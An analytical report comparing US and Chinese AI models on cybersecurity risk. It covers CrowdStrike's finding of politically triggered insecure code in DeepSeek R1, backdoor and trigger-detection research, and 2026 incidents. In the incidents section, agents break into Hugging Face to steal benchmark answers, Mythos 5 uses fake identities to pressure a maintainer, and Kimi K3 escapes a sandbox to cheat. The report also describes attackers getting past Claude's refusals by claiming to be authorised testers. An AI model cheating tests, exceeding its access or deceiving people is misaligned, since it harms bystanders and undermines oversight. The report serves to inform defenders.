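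50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 responses

With no added detail, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open-weight model, so R1 was only slightly worse to begin with. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative figure:

(27.2 − 19) / 19 = 43%

In absolute terms, about eight more answers in every hundred had a severe flaw.

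Each version of the prompt produced only 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 when the prompt did not mention Tibet. If each response were independent and mentioning Tibet had no effect, a difference that large would still occur about 3% of the time, or in three or four of 120 comparisons. The Tibet result would be unconvincing by itself, but CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. That pattern is better evidence, although CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

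Another AI model classified the code as vulnerable or not, and its classifications matched a human's in 91% of the 85 cases checked. Random errors would mostly hide a real difference rather than create a false one. But if the model was more likely to flag code as vulnerable because it mentioned Tibet, that bias could have produced part of the effect.

CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so DeepSeek's filters cannot have caused these results. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 sometimes planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then refused in a single sentence. A smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers often had even stronger biases than R1. Distillation can therefore introduce this kind of problem into a model of American origin.

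CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone at DeepSeek wanted R1 to write insecure code for Tibetans, and the results can be explained without such intent. It favours emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes how it acts elsewhere. A model trained to treat Falun Gong as a bad subject might associate the name with bad behaviour in general, and write worse code when the name appears. A simpler explanation is that the training that makes R1 refuse nearly half of these requests may also make it answer some of the others carelessly.

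Accidental triggers, which *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) calls natural backdoors, also occur in models with no political training. In one of the paper's examples, renaming a variable from "id" to "jupyter_eid" made StarCoder, an open coding model, describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project. In another, renaming "path" to "filename" moved a piece of insecure code from sixth to second in search results from Microsoft's CodeBERT. An odd response to a particular word is therefore not, by itself, evidence that someone planned it.

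CrowdStrike's follow-up tested a more elaborate request for a Uyghur community website. R1 built a working site but left its administration page open to anyone, and in 35% of attempts it stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. Its website for a football fan club had less serious flaws. The follow-up supports the first result but is not an independent replication, because CrowdStrike, which sells security software, ran both tests. R1's weights are public, so another team could rerun the original test with new tasks and human judges. The new test should also include words that are sensitive in America and test American models in the same way.

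### Planted backdoors

A developer, or someone else with access to the training data, could deliberately plant a backdoor by training the model to behave normally until it encounters a trigger, such as an unusual phrase or the name of a particular company. The model would then do something harmful, perhaps by writing code with a flaw that the attacker knows how to exploit.

Ordinary tests can easily miss this because the trigger has to appear in them. If a trigger occurs in a fraction *q* of prompts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen test prompts all miss it is

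(1 − *q*)^*n*

A test with 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing a trigger phrase that occurs once in a million prompts. A competent attacker would make detection even less likely by choosing a phrase that no tester would think of using.

Something similar can happen without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. Both models then behaved well in a standard test, however much insecure code the mixture contained. When an instruction placed them in a programming context, they gave harmful answers, and the rate rose with the share of insecure code in the mixture. A model from either country can therefore pass a safety test and still give harmful answers in another context.

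This evidence does not demonstrate a planted backdoor in a released model from either country, though one is possible. CrowdStrike found a statistical tendency in DeepSeek's model that probably arose by accident. Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* reports that researchers found an apparently intentional backdoor in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers and companies under the Chinese government's control. That would be a flaw in the company's software. Someone who downloaded only the model's weights would not get it, because weights are just numbers and contain no links to servers. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the researchers introduced the insecure code themselves, so it is not evidence that OpenAI released a backdoored model.

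How reassuring this should be depends on how likely the tests were to find one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, and a test finds nothing. If the test had only a 1% chance of detecting a real backdoor, the probability remains at about 4.95%. If it had a 90% chance, the probability falls to

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) = 0.5%

The second result is evidence that the behaviour is absent, but the first shows little more than a failure to find it. A test with obvious words such as "Taiwan" might be good at finding political triggers, but a bank would learn almost nothing from it about a trigger based on the bank's own name.

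Open weights make the search easier, because researchers can examine the model's internal features as well as its answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses a method that lets researchers look for differences between two models without knowing in advance what they are. The method found features for political alignment, which are presumably active whenever someone asks about Chinese politics. A feature that responds only to one secret phrase would be harder to find, because it might never be active in the text used for the comparison.

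Outsiders can't examine a closed model's weights. A buyer who distrusts a developer can therefore check an open-weight Chinese model in more ways than a closed model from any country, though few buyers have the skill to do so. Users of closed American models mostly rely on the company's honesty and on American law to deter it from planting hidden behaviour.

### Government access to user data

The Center for Internet Security says DeepSeek stores users' prompts, its answers, account details and device information on servers in China. The center considers this data a likely target for Chinese espionage.

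The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese companies to assist the intelligence services. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies seek data for national security or a criminal investigation. The agencies need official approval, but this is not the same as permission from an independent court.

American authorities can demand data too. Police generally need a judge's warrant to get the contents of someone's communications from a service provider. The CLOUD Act of 2018 can require an American provider to hand over data it controls even if the server is abroad. Intelligence agencies have had a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States with help from American companies. A special court approves the programme's rules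 but not each target. Section 702 could plausibly cover prompts that a foreign customer sends to an American AI service.

The main difference is that American companies can challenge an order before independent judges, and some have. This is a substantial advantage for a user in Chicago but a smaller one for a company in Brazil, because Section 702 targets foreigners and most of its safeguards protect Americans. For a foreign government worried about American spying, an American host may even be a greater concern than a Chinese one.

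When a company runs the weights on its own machines, there is no outside host, so a government could order only that company to hand over prompts. Running the model locally does not remove the political slant or the insecure code, since testers found both in weights they ran themselves.

Running a model locally also does not guarantee that a company's data stays on its own machines if the model works as an agent. An agent that can read the company's files and use the internet could send those files elsewhere, because of a hidden trigger or because someone hijacked it. Cutting off its internet access would prevent this but make the agent much less useful, and the model could still write a flaw into a program that the company later puts online.

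## Incidents involving US and Chinese models

Tests give only limited evidence of what might happen outside a laboratory, so people on both sides of the dispute also cite real incidents. In some, a person used a model to attack somebody. In others, a model attacked an outside organisation or cheated in a test without anyone telling it to.

### Misuse by people

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps,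 but Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work.

The attackers got past Claude's trained refusals by claiming to be security professionals doing defensive tests. After noticing the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days tracing it, closed the accounts it found, and warned victims and the authorities. Claude also accidentally hindered the attackers by sometimes reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so they had to check its claims.

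Outsiders can't see Anthropic's logs, so they can't verify the 80 to 90% figure or the link to the Chinese state. Anthropic had reasons both to understate the case, since its own product did the hacking, and to exaggerate it, since the company recommends Claude to defenders.

A larger campaign ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for an espionage group linked to China. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that over 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence companies, in at least 14 countries. The group used ARTEX, an open-source harness for running AI agents in an attack, and a person stepped in with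 instructions in Chinese when there was a decision to make.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It also told reporters that the attackers had compromised about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The attackers' success rate was therefore under 5% by the first figure and about 70% by the second.

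CrowdStrike's staff detected the attacks. They learned how the group used AI because the group's server sometimes exposed the agents' transcripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). Neither of the two reports that article drew on cited confirmation from a government or a victim. It is unclear whether the group used DeepSeek's hosted service or ran the weights itself. In either case, any safeguards the model had did not prevent the campaign.

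The difference between 200 targets and 30 does not show that Chinese models make larger attacks possible. The campaigns were about thirteen months apart, and AI agents improved a great deal in that time. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The group therefore probably could have chosen an American model.

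Adam Gleave predicts that attackers will move to the least protected model, and an account from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, supports him. TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly capable and cheap to run and has weak cyber safeguards, while Western models' safeguards take much more effort to bypass (NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). As of August 2026, TeamT5 had not recorded an attack that used the more powerful Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers.

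Other evidence counts against Gleave. CrowdStrike examined four hacking groups active between May and August 2026, working in Chinese, Russian, Indonesian, and a mix of Spanish and English. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that they mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. Often they, too, just told the model that the work was authorised. Attackers seem willing to use a model with stronger safeguards if it is good enough and they can talk their way past its refusals.

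### Unauthorised action by models

In most known cases where a model attacked someone without being told to, the model was American. The table also includes Kimi K3, which left a test environment but attacked no one.

| Incident (2026) | Model | Safeguards | Known harm | Detected or disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model | Loosened for the test | Access to some internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face |
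| Anthropic's evaluations | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Lowered, or model unreleased | Stolen credentials, uploaded malware | Anthropic |
| Meta's test | A Meta model | Lowered, or model unreleased | Hacked an outside organisation | Meta |
| UK AISI's evaluation | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers off | None found | UK AISI |
| Frontier Security's test | Kimi K3 | As published | None, beyond a spoiled test | Frontier Security |

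While taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers, Scientific American reports. The magazine quotes one view that the agent had "not gone rogue", because it was cheating at a task it had been given. That fairly describes its goal, but OpenAI had not authorised it to attack another company, and a cheating agent can do as much damage as one with aims of its own.

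Anthropic's models reached real systems after a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left them with internet access, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the models had breached three organisations in evaluations dating back to April, about three months before Anthropic disclosed the breaches. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes a broadly similar case involving Meta.

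UK AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, and 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The behaviour began on 25 July. UK AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

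Human mistakes gave the models the opportunity to misbehave in several of these cases, but do not fully explain why they did. Some of UK AISI's instructions wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed, which may have pushed the agents towards extreme measures. In other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to finish the task properly. UK AISI does not know when the agent realised that it was dealing with real people, or whether it thought they were part of the exercise.

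Frontier Security, an American company, was testing Kimi K3's defensive skills when the model found that it could reach the internet. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model downloaded the answers from a public website instead of solving the task. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said this showed that K3 lacked guardrails and was "a very good hacking model". Callahan's *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (2026) reports that UK AISI, whose software Frontier had used, blamed Frontier's configuration.

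Singer's conclusion goes well beyond his evidence. Looking up an answer takes little hacking skill, and government testers found Kimi K3 much less skilled at hacking than the leading American models. Every model in UK AISI's study cheated at times, so cheating does not set K3 apart from the American models either. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive work, which is better evidence for Singer's claim about guardrails.

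The case is not good evidence that K3 is more restrained than American models, either. K3 could get its answers from a public website without attacking anyone, while OpenAI's agents broke into a company for answers that were not public. A fair comparison would give K3 a task whose answers were also not public.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Hugging Face discovered the July breach with a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. The attack had produced a log of more than 17,000 events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse the log because people would have needed days. It first tried frontier models through their developers' commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

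The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Within hours, its agents worked out the sequence of events, identified the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The log contained some of those credentials, so keeping it in-house also avoided sending them to another company. Hugging Face refers to more than one blocked service, while Fortune (2026) mentions one unnamed American model, so it is unclear how many the company tried before switching.

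At the start of CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, host Sebastian Mallaby says that China had "actually helped to maintain cybersecurity" in this case. Z.ai deserves some credit for publishing a capable model, but Hugging Face did the work itself, and the open weights mattered more to Hugging Face than the model's Chinese origin.

Based on this, Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

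CNA quotes Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue as saying that all defenders everywhere need more powerful models "without restrictions". Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, argues that safeguards put legitimate defenders at a disadvantage if they restrict them while attackers can still get capable models elsewhere. He expects this disadvantage to grow as open models improve.

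The 2025 espionage campaign supports part of this argument, because its operators lied about their purpose and got help that Hugging Face could not get by telling the truth. But safeguards also hindered those attackers, who had to invent a cover story and lost their accounts once Anthropic caught them. Hugging Face's own attacker was also unusual. It was free of restrictions because OpenAI had loosened the safeguards for a test, not because anyone had access to open weights.

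Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, replied that American companies should change who gets access instead of removing the safeguards. Providers would give their strongest cyber abilities to vetted defenders and keep restricting everyone else. OpenAI has such a programme and announced on 21 July that it had added Hugging Face.

Vetted access is a good solution for organisations that apply early. It came too late for Hugging Face, which had already analysed the attack, and a small hospital may never have heard of such programmes or may fail the checks. It also doesn't help a company that is unwilling to send stolen passwords to an outside provider. Kothari's remedy and Hugging Face's advice are compatible, and a well-prepared company would probably want both a vetted account and a model on its own servers. Neither requires a provider to drop its safeguards for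 the general public.

### Who notices an incident

The provider of a closed model can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers 37 separately labelled groups or operations. If one of them had run downloaded weights on its own servers, the model's developer would have had no logs to search. Such reports make a company's models look dangerous, but they also indicate that the company monitors for misuse. In its 2025 report, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude.

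Misuse of open weights is often discovered only because the attackers were careless. Vapor Panda exposed its transcripts. In a case Bloomberg reviewed, researchers found thousands of a hacking company's screenshots on a public shared drive, some showing its use of ChatGPT. Even then, researchers may not know which model the attackers used. CrowdStrike could not identify a second commercial model used in the Vapor Panda campaign, and NDTV reports that TeamT5 often has the same difficulty.

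A provider that keeps logs may still fail to notice or report misuse. The four groups CrowdStrike described relied largely on Claude, yet the public learned of them because they left their own servers open. Anthropic may have banned them without announcing it, or may have missed them. The sample is small but useful because the groups' discovery did not depend on any provider's logs. Claude was the most common model in the sample, but all four groups were careless about security, and more careful attackers may prefer different models.

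The known cases of unauthorised action are also a biased sample, because testers have examined American models more closely under risky conditions. UK AISI receives advanced models under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to Country News, and can switch off their classifiers. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 78 of its 122 runs. The voluntary American system for testing closed models before release does not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anyone can test these models after release, but testers are not obliged to report the results.

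Because the US models ran with lowered safeguards, their incidents are weak evidence of what an ordinary Claude or ChatGPT customer would see. They are better evidence of the danger to bystanders, since developers do run their models this way and the harm to Hugging Face did not depend on its being an OpenAI customer. What Kimi K3 did was much less serious, but it was the version anyone could download, so its behaviour is better evidence of how that model acts in normal use.

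Some incidents may never be attributed to the right model. When Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it. Jordan Schneider said on CFR's podcast that the company was convinced the threat was on the level of a hostile state and that it suspected China. Without OpenAI's admission, the most serious American incident of the year might have remained unexplained or been recorded as a Chinese attack.

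### Why counts by country mislead

The attacker, model and victim in an incident can each come from a different country. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Chinese attackers used an American model. Kimi K3's test is even harder to assign to a country. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident database, lists the test as taking place in Britain, but the company that ran it was American. The entry also records no direct harm, yet a simple tally would give the test the same weight as the breach of Hugging Face.

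It is just as unclear what counts as one incident. UK AISI's evaluation could be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions, though UK AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Counts over time can also be hard to interpret. The Vanguard USA reports that CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in most of October. Attacks probably increased as ARTEX spread, but CrowdStrike may also have become better at recognising them.

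Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use one country's closed model and another country's open-weight model:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual attacks | 100 | 300 |
| Share that becomes public | 60% | 10% |
| Attacks the public knows about | 60 | 30 |
| Total uses of the model | 10 million | 60 million |
| Attacks per million uses | 10 | 5 |

The closed model has twice as many publicly reported attacks, although criminals used the open model three times as often. Relative to total use, the closed model again ranks worse. Estimating the actual number of attacks requires dividing the public number by the share of attacks that become public, and nobody knows that share for downloaded weights. Their total use is also unknown, since one download can serve a single hobbyist or a large company.

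Even with perfect data, the right denominator would depend on the question. A government worried about hospitals should care about the 300 attacks, because a few million more honest users would lower the rate per use without protecting any patients. Someone judging the safeguards would want the share of attempted attacks in which the model gave real help. The provider of a closed model could estimate that share from its logs if it could recognise the attempts that succeeded as well as those it blocked, but nobody could estimate it for open-weight models run on private servers.

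For unauthorised action, the obvious denominator is the number of runs on the same task, with the same internet access, instructions and safeguards. AISI's figures come closest to this:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Both models that misbehaved were American, but their rates of misbehavior differed widely. The gap may be smaller than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so a single bad run may have caused several others. The faulty instructions may also have affected some models more than others.

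The clean record of the other five is weak evidence about any one of them. If they shared the 44 runs equally, each had about nine. A model that misbehaved in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, would still have a chance of about

0.79^9 = 12%

of getting through nine independent runs without an incident.

A fair comparison between the countries would need many more runs per model and several models from each country, all released the same way. UK AISI could do this with open-weight models such as Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro without asking either developer to switch anything off. After what happened in July, it would also have to block the agents' access to outsiders. If it wanted to see what they would do with that access, it would have to build a convincing imitation of the internet for them to attack.

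## Open release, restricted access and who gets the models

A developer whose model is good at hacking has to decide who may use that skill. In 2026 the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI gave vetted users access to it and sold everyone else versions that refuse most advanced cyber work, while the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek published their models' weights. Some US companies have also published weights, and some Chinese companies have restricted access.

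### Anthropic's vetted users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, which use the model to look for flaws in widely used software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how it chose them.

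A week later Anthropic announced Fable 5, a public model of the same class. It blocks some high-risk cyber and biology requests and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains. Only vetted users got Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model. Vetted users therefore get access to skills that the public model already has, and someone who defeated Fable's safeguards could use them too.

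In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to a wider group, in three tiers. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
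| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

An individual has to show a passport or similar document. A company that wants Red Team Access has to attest to background checks and other security controls, and a small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been in business for at least a year. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to check for misuse, and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a policy violation.

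Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Even two days may be too long for a company that first applies during an attack.

### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version, for users in the highest tier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

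In an example OpenAI published in May, someone asks GPT-5.5 for an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary version blocks the request or offers something safer, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable copies. The trusted version, which requires approval, builds a vulnerable server and the code to attack it.

In August OpenAI reorganised access into Daybreak Blue, for general defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for advanced testing. Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced cyber requests that each version completed in an internal test:

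| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to how often these requests were refused, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training. This is some evidence that the American advantage in CAISI's refusal tests does not come only from filters. But OpenAI wrote the requests and may have picked ones that Sol was likely to refuse. It also does not report trying jailbreaks.

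OpenAI has since become stricter about its newest models. In August it offered both tiers, Blue and Red, to approved individuals. By the end of November, according to OpenAI, individuals could no longer apply for Red, and Blue no longer reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Independent researchers who join Blue now get fewer refusals only on older models. Companies with Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

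Ordinary Daybreak members are not allowed to use the programme to serve their own customers, but OpenAI lets some companies, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM, build the models into security products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A hospital that could never qualify for access itself may benefit by buying one of those products. The arrangement also gives OpenAI and Anthropic influence over which security companies have the best tools to sell.

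### Who is left out

Neither programme is limited to Americans, but where an applicant is based can count against it. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers the local legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the capability, and the risk that a government compels access. A bank in Shanghai would probably fail on compelled access, whatever its intentions. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

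Foreign members also depend on American policy after they join. In June Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a White House directive against their use by foreigners. When the government relented, Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. A European power company could reasonably conclude that its access was less secure than an American competitor's, even if both had passed the same checks.

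Academics can also struggle to get special access. Hanna Foerster told Hall that it is much harder to get for those who study attacks than for those who study defence. Open-weight models have no application process, so a researcher in Nairobi and a ransomware gang can get them equally easily.

### How far the two countries' practices overlap

The main open releases of 2026 came from China: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4. Among US companies, OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 and Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August 2026. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese lab in almost every month of 2026.

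Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* suggests two reasons Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. DeepSeek's success showed start-ups that an open release attracts investors and staff. Chinese companies also have too few advanced chips to serve many customers while training their next models, and publishing the weights lets other companies run the models on their own chips. The article adds that American companies keep even their less advanced models closed, which is mostly right, though OpenAI's gpt-oss is an exception.

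| Practice | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer, Ergo | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 |
| Early access for chosen security partners | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
| Keeping a flagship closed | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Alibaba's latest Qwen |
| Limiting cyber use of the widely released version | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tencent's Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro |

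The approaches are less similar in practice than they look in the table. Z.ai's partners had GLM-5.3 eleven days before everyone else, while Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview for months and the public never got it in that form. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' capabilities, so even vetted defenders can't get the missing capabilities from those versions, whereas Anthropic left the capabilities in place and restricted who could use them.

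Chinese practice may move closer to American practice. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect Beijing to allow free release of basic capabilities, review frontier capabilities and restrict the most sensitive models to domestic use.

### What the usage figures measure

OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can use models from many companies. Seven of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. Mozilla ranked the models by tokens, so one company running a cheap model all day could count for more than thousands of people who each ask Claude a few questions.

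OpenRouter's data also cover only a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter carries only 1 to 2% of the world's tokens and that its traffic leans towards open models. The digest is a weak source for the exact figure, but the data clearly exclude conversations in ChatGPT and contracts that companies sign directly with Anthropic. They also miss some use of open models because, as *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out, many people run small models on their own computers.

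Vercel, an American cloud company, publishes figures on which models its customers' applications use. The shares below combine Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) with its report for the previous month.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |

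Vercel's "open-weight" category counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so these are really figures for four Chinese developers. Their tokens were cheap. In July each one cost, relative to a token from any other developer,

(8.6 / 36) / (91.4 / 64) = 0.17

or about a sixth as much. The open-weight share then reached 62% of tokens on 22 August, a record, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

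Counting businesses gives a much smaller figure. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, found that 6.1% of those paying for AI in July paid a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. In July, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Ramp probably misses companies that run models on their own servers or pay for them through a general cloud bill. Even so, a fairly small number of businesses probably use Chinese models very heavily.

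These figures don't measure how far cyber capability has spread. Most of the tokens presumably go to ordinary programming and office work, and the figures don't include attackers who run downloaded weights.

### American companies that build on Chinese models

Some well-known American companies have adapted the weights of Chinese models. Nolan reports that Harvey, a legal technology company that OpenAI has backed, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company that does much of its business in the United States, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen for document reviews that it used to run on Claude.

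Thomson Reuters now has to provide the safeguards that Anthropic used to provide. Weak safeguards would probably do little harm in document review, since the users are lawyers and the task is narrow.

Cloud companies that host Chinese models for many customers need to be more careful, because they can't know what each customer will do. Amazon sells both Claude and Chinese models on Bedrock, its AI service. Anthropic withholds its cyber programme from most Bedrock customers because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings. Z.ai has no comparable control over its GLM 5 model there, so Amazon decides how much monitoring is enough.

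Hosting contracts could give Chinese developers more say over how their models are used. According to a Reuters report that Nolan summarises, Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting Kimi K3, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. Such a contract could also require the host to filter dangerous requests. The unresolved issues in the report were revenue, access to data and how to audit token use.

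### Whether restricted access buys defenders time

Closed models have led open ones by roughly four to seven months in cyber capability. UK AISI describes this lead as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. To benefit, they have to use the stronger model to find software flaws, confirm them, report them to the software's maintainers, and write and test fixes. Customers then have to install the fixes before attackers get a comparable open model, so a delay at any step uses up some of the lead.

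On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. Although Z.ai is only one company, its release ended Mythos Preview's head start on that skill.

| Group | Access announced | Time before GLM-5.3's weights came out |
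|---|---|---|
| About 50 first Glasswing members | 7 April | 140 days |
| About 150 more members | 2 June | At most 84 days |
| Applicants to the expanded programme | 6 October | None |

The October applicants got newer models than Mythos Preview, which may have given them a lead over the next open model, but the programme gave them no lead over GLM-5.3. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June. But a fix by a Glasswing member such as Microsoft protects many organisations outside the programme. Anthropic estimates that an attack on most members' code could affect more than 100 million people.

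There is good evidence that defenders used the time to find flaws. The first members found more than 10,000 serious ones within about two months. There is less evidence that they fixed them. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, a scanning product, helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But the product was running on Opus 4.8, a public model, at the time, so those repairs aren't evidence of what the restricted release achieved.

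Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. OpenAI's experience was similar. It had found over 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system and was still working to get them disclosed and fixed. It also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Google fixed the one that OpenAI describes in detail. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced grants in August for patching open-source software.

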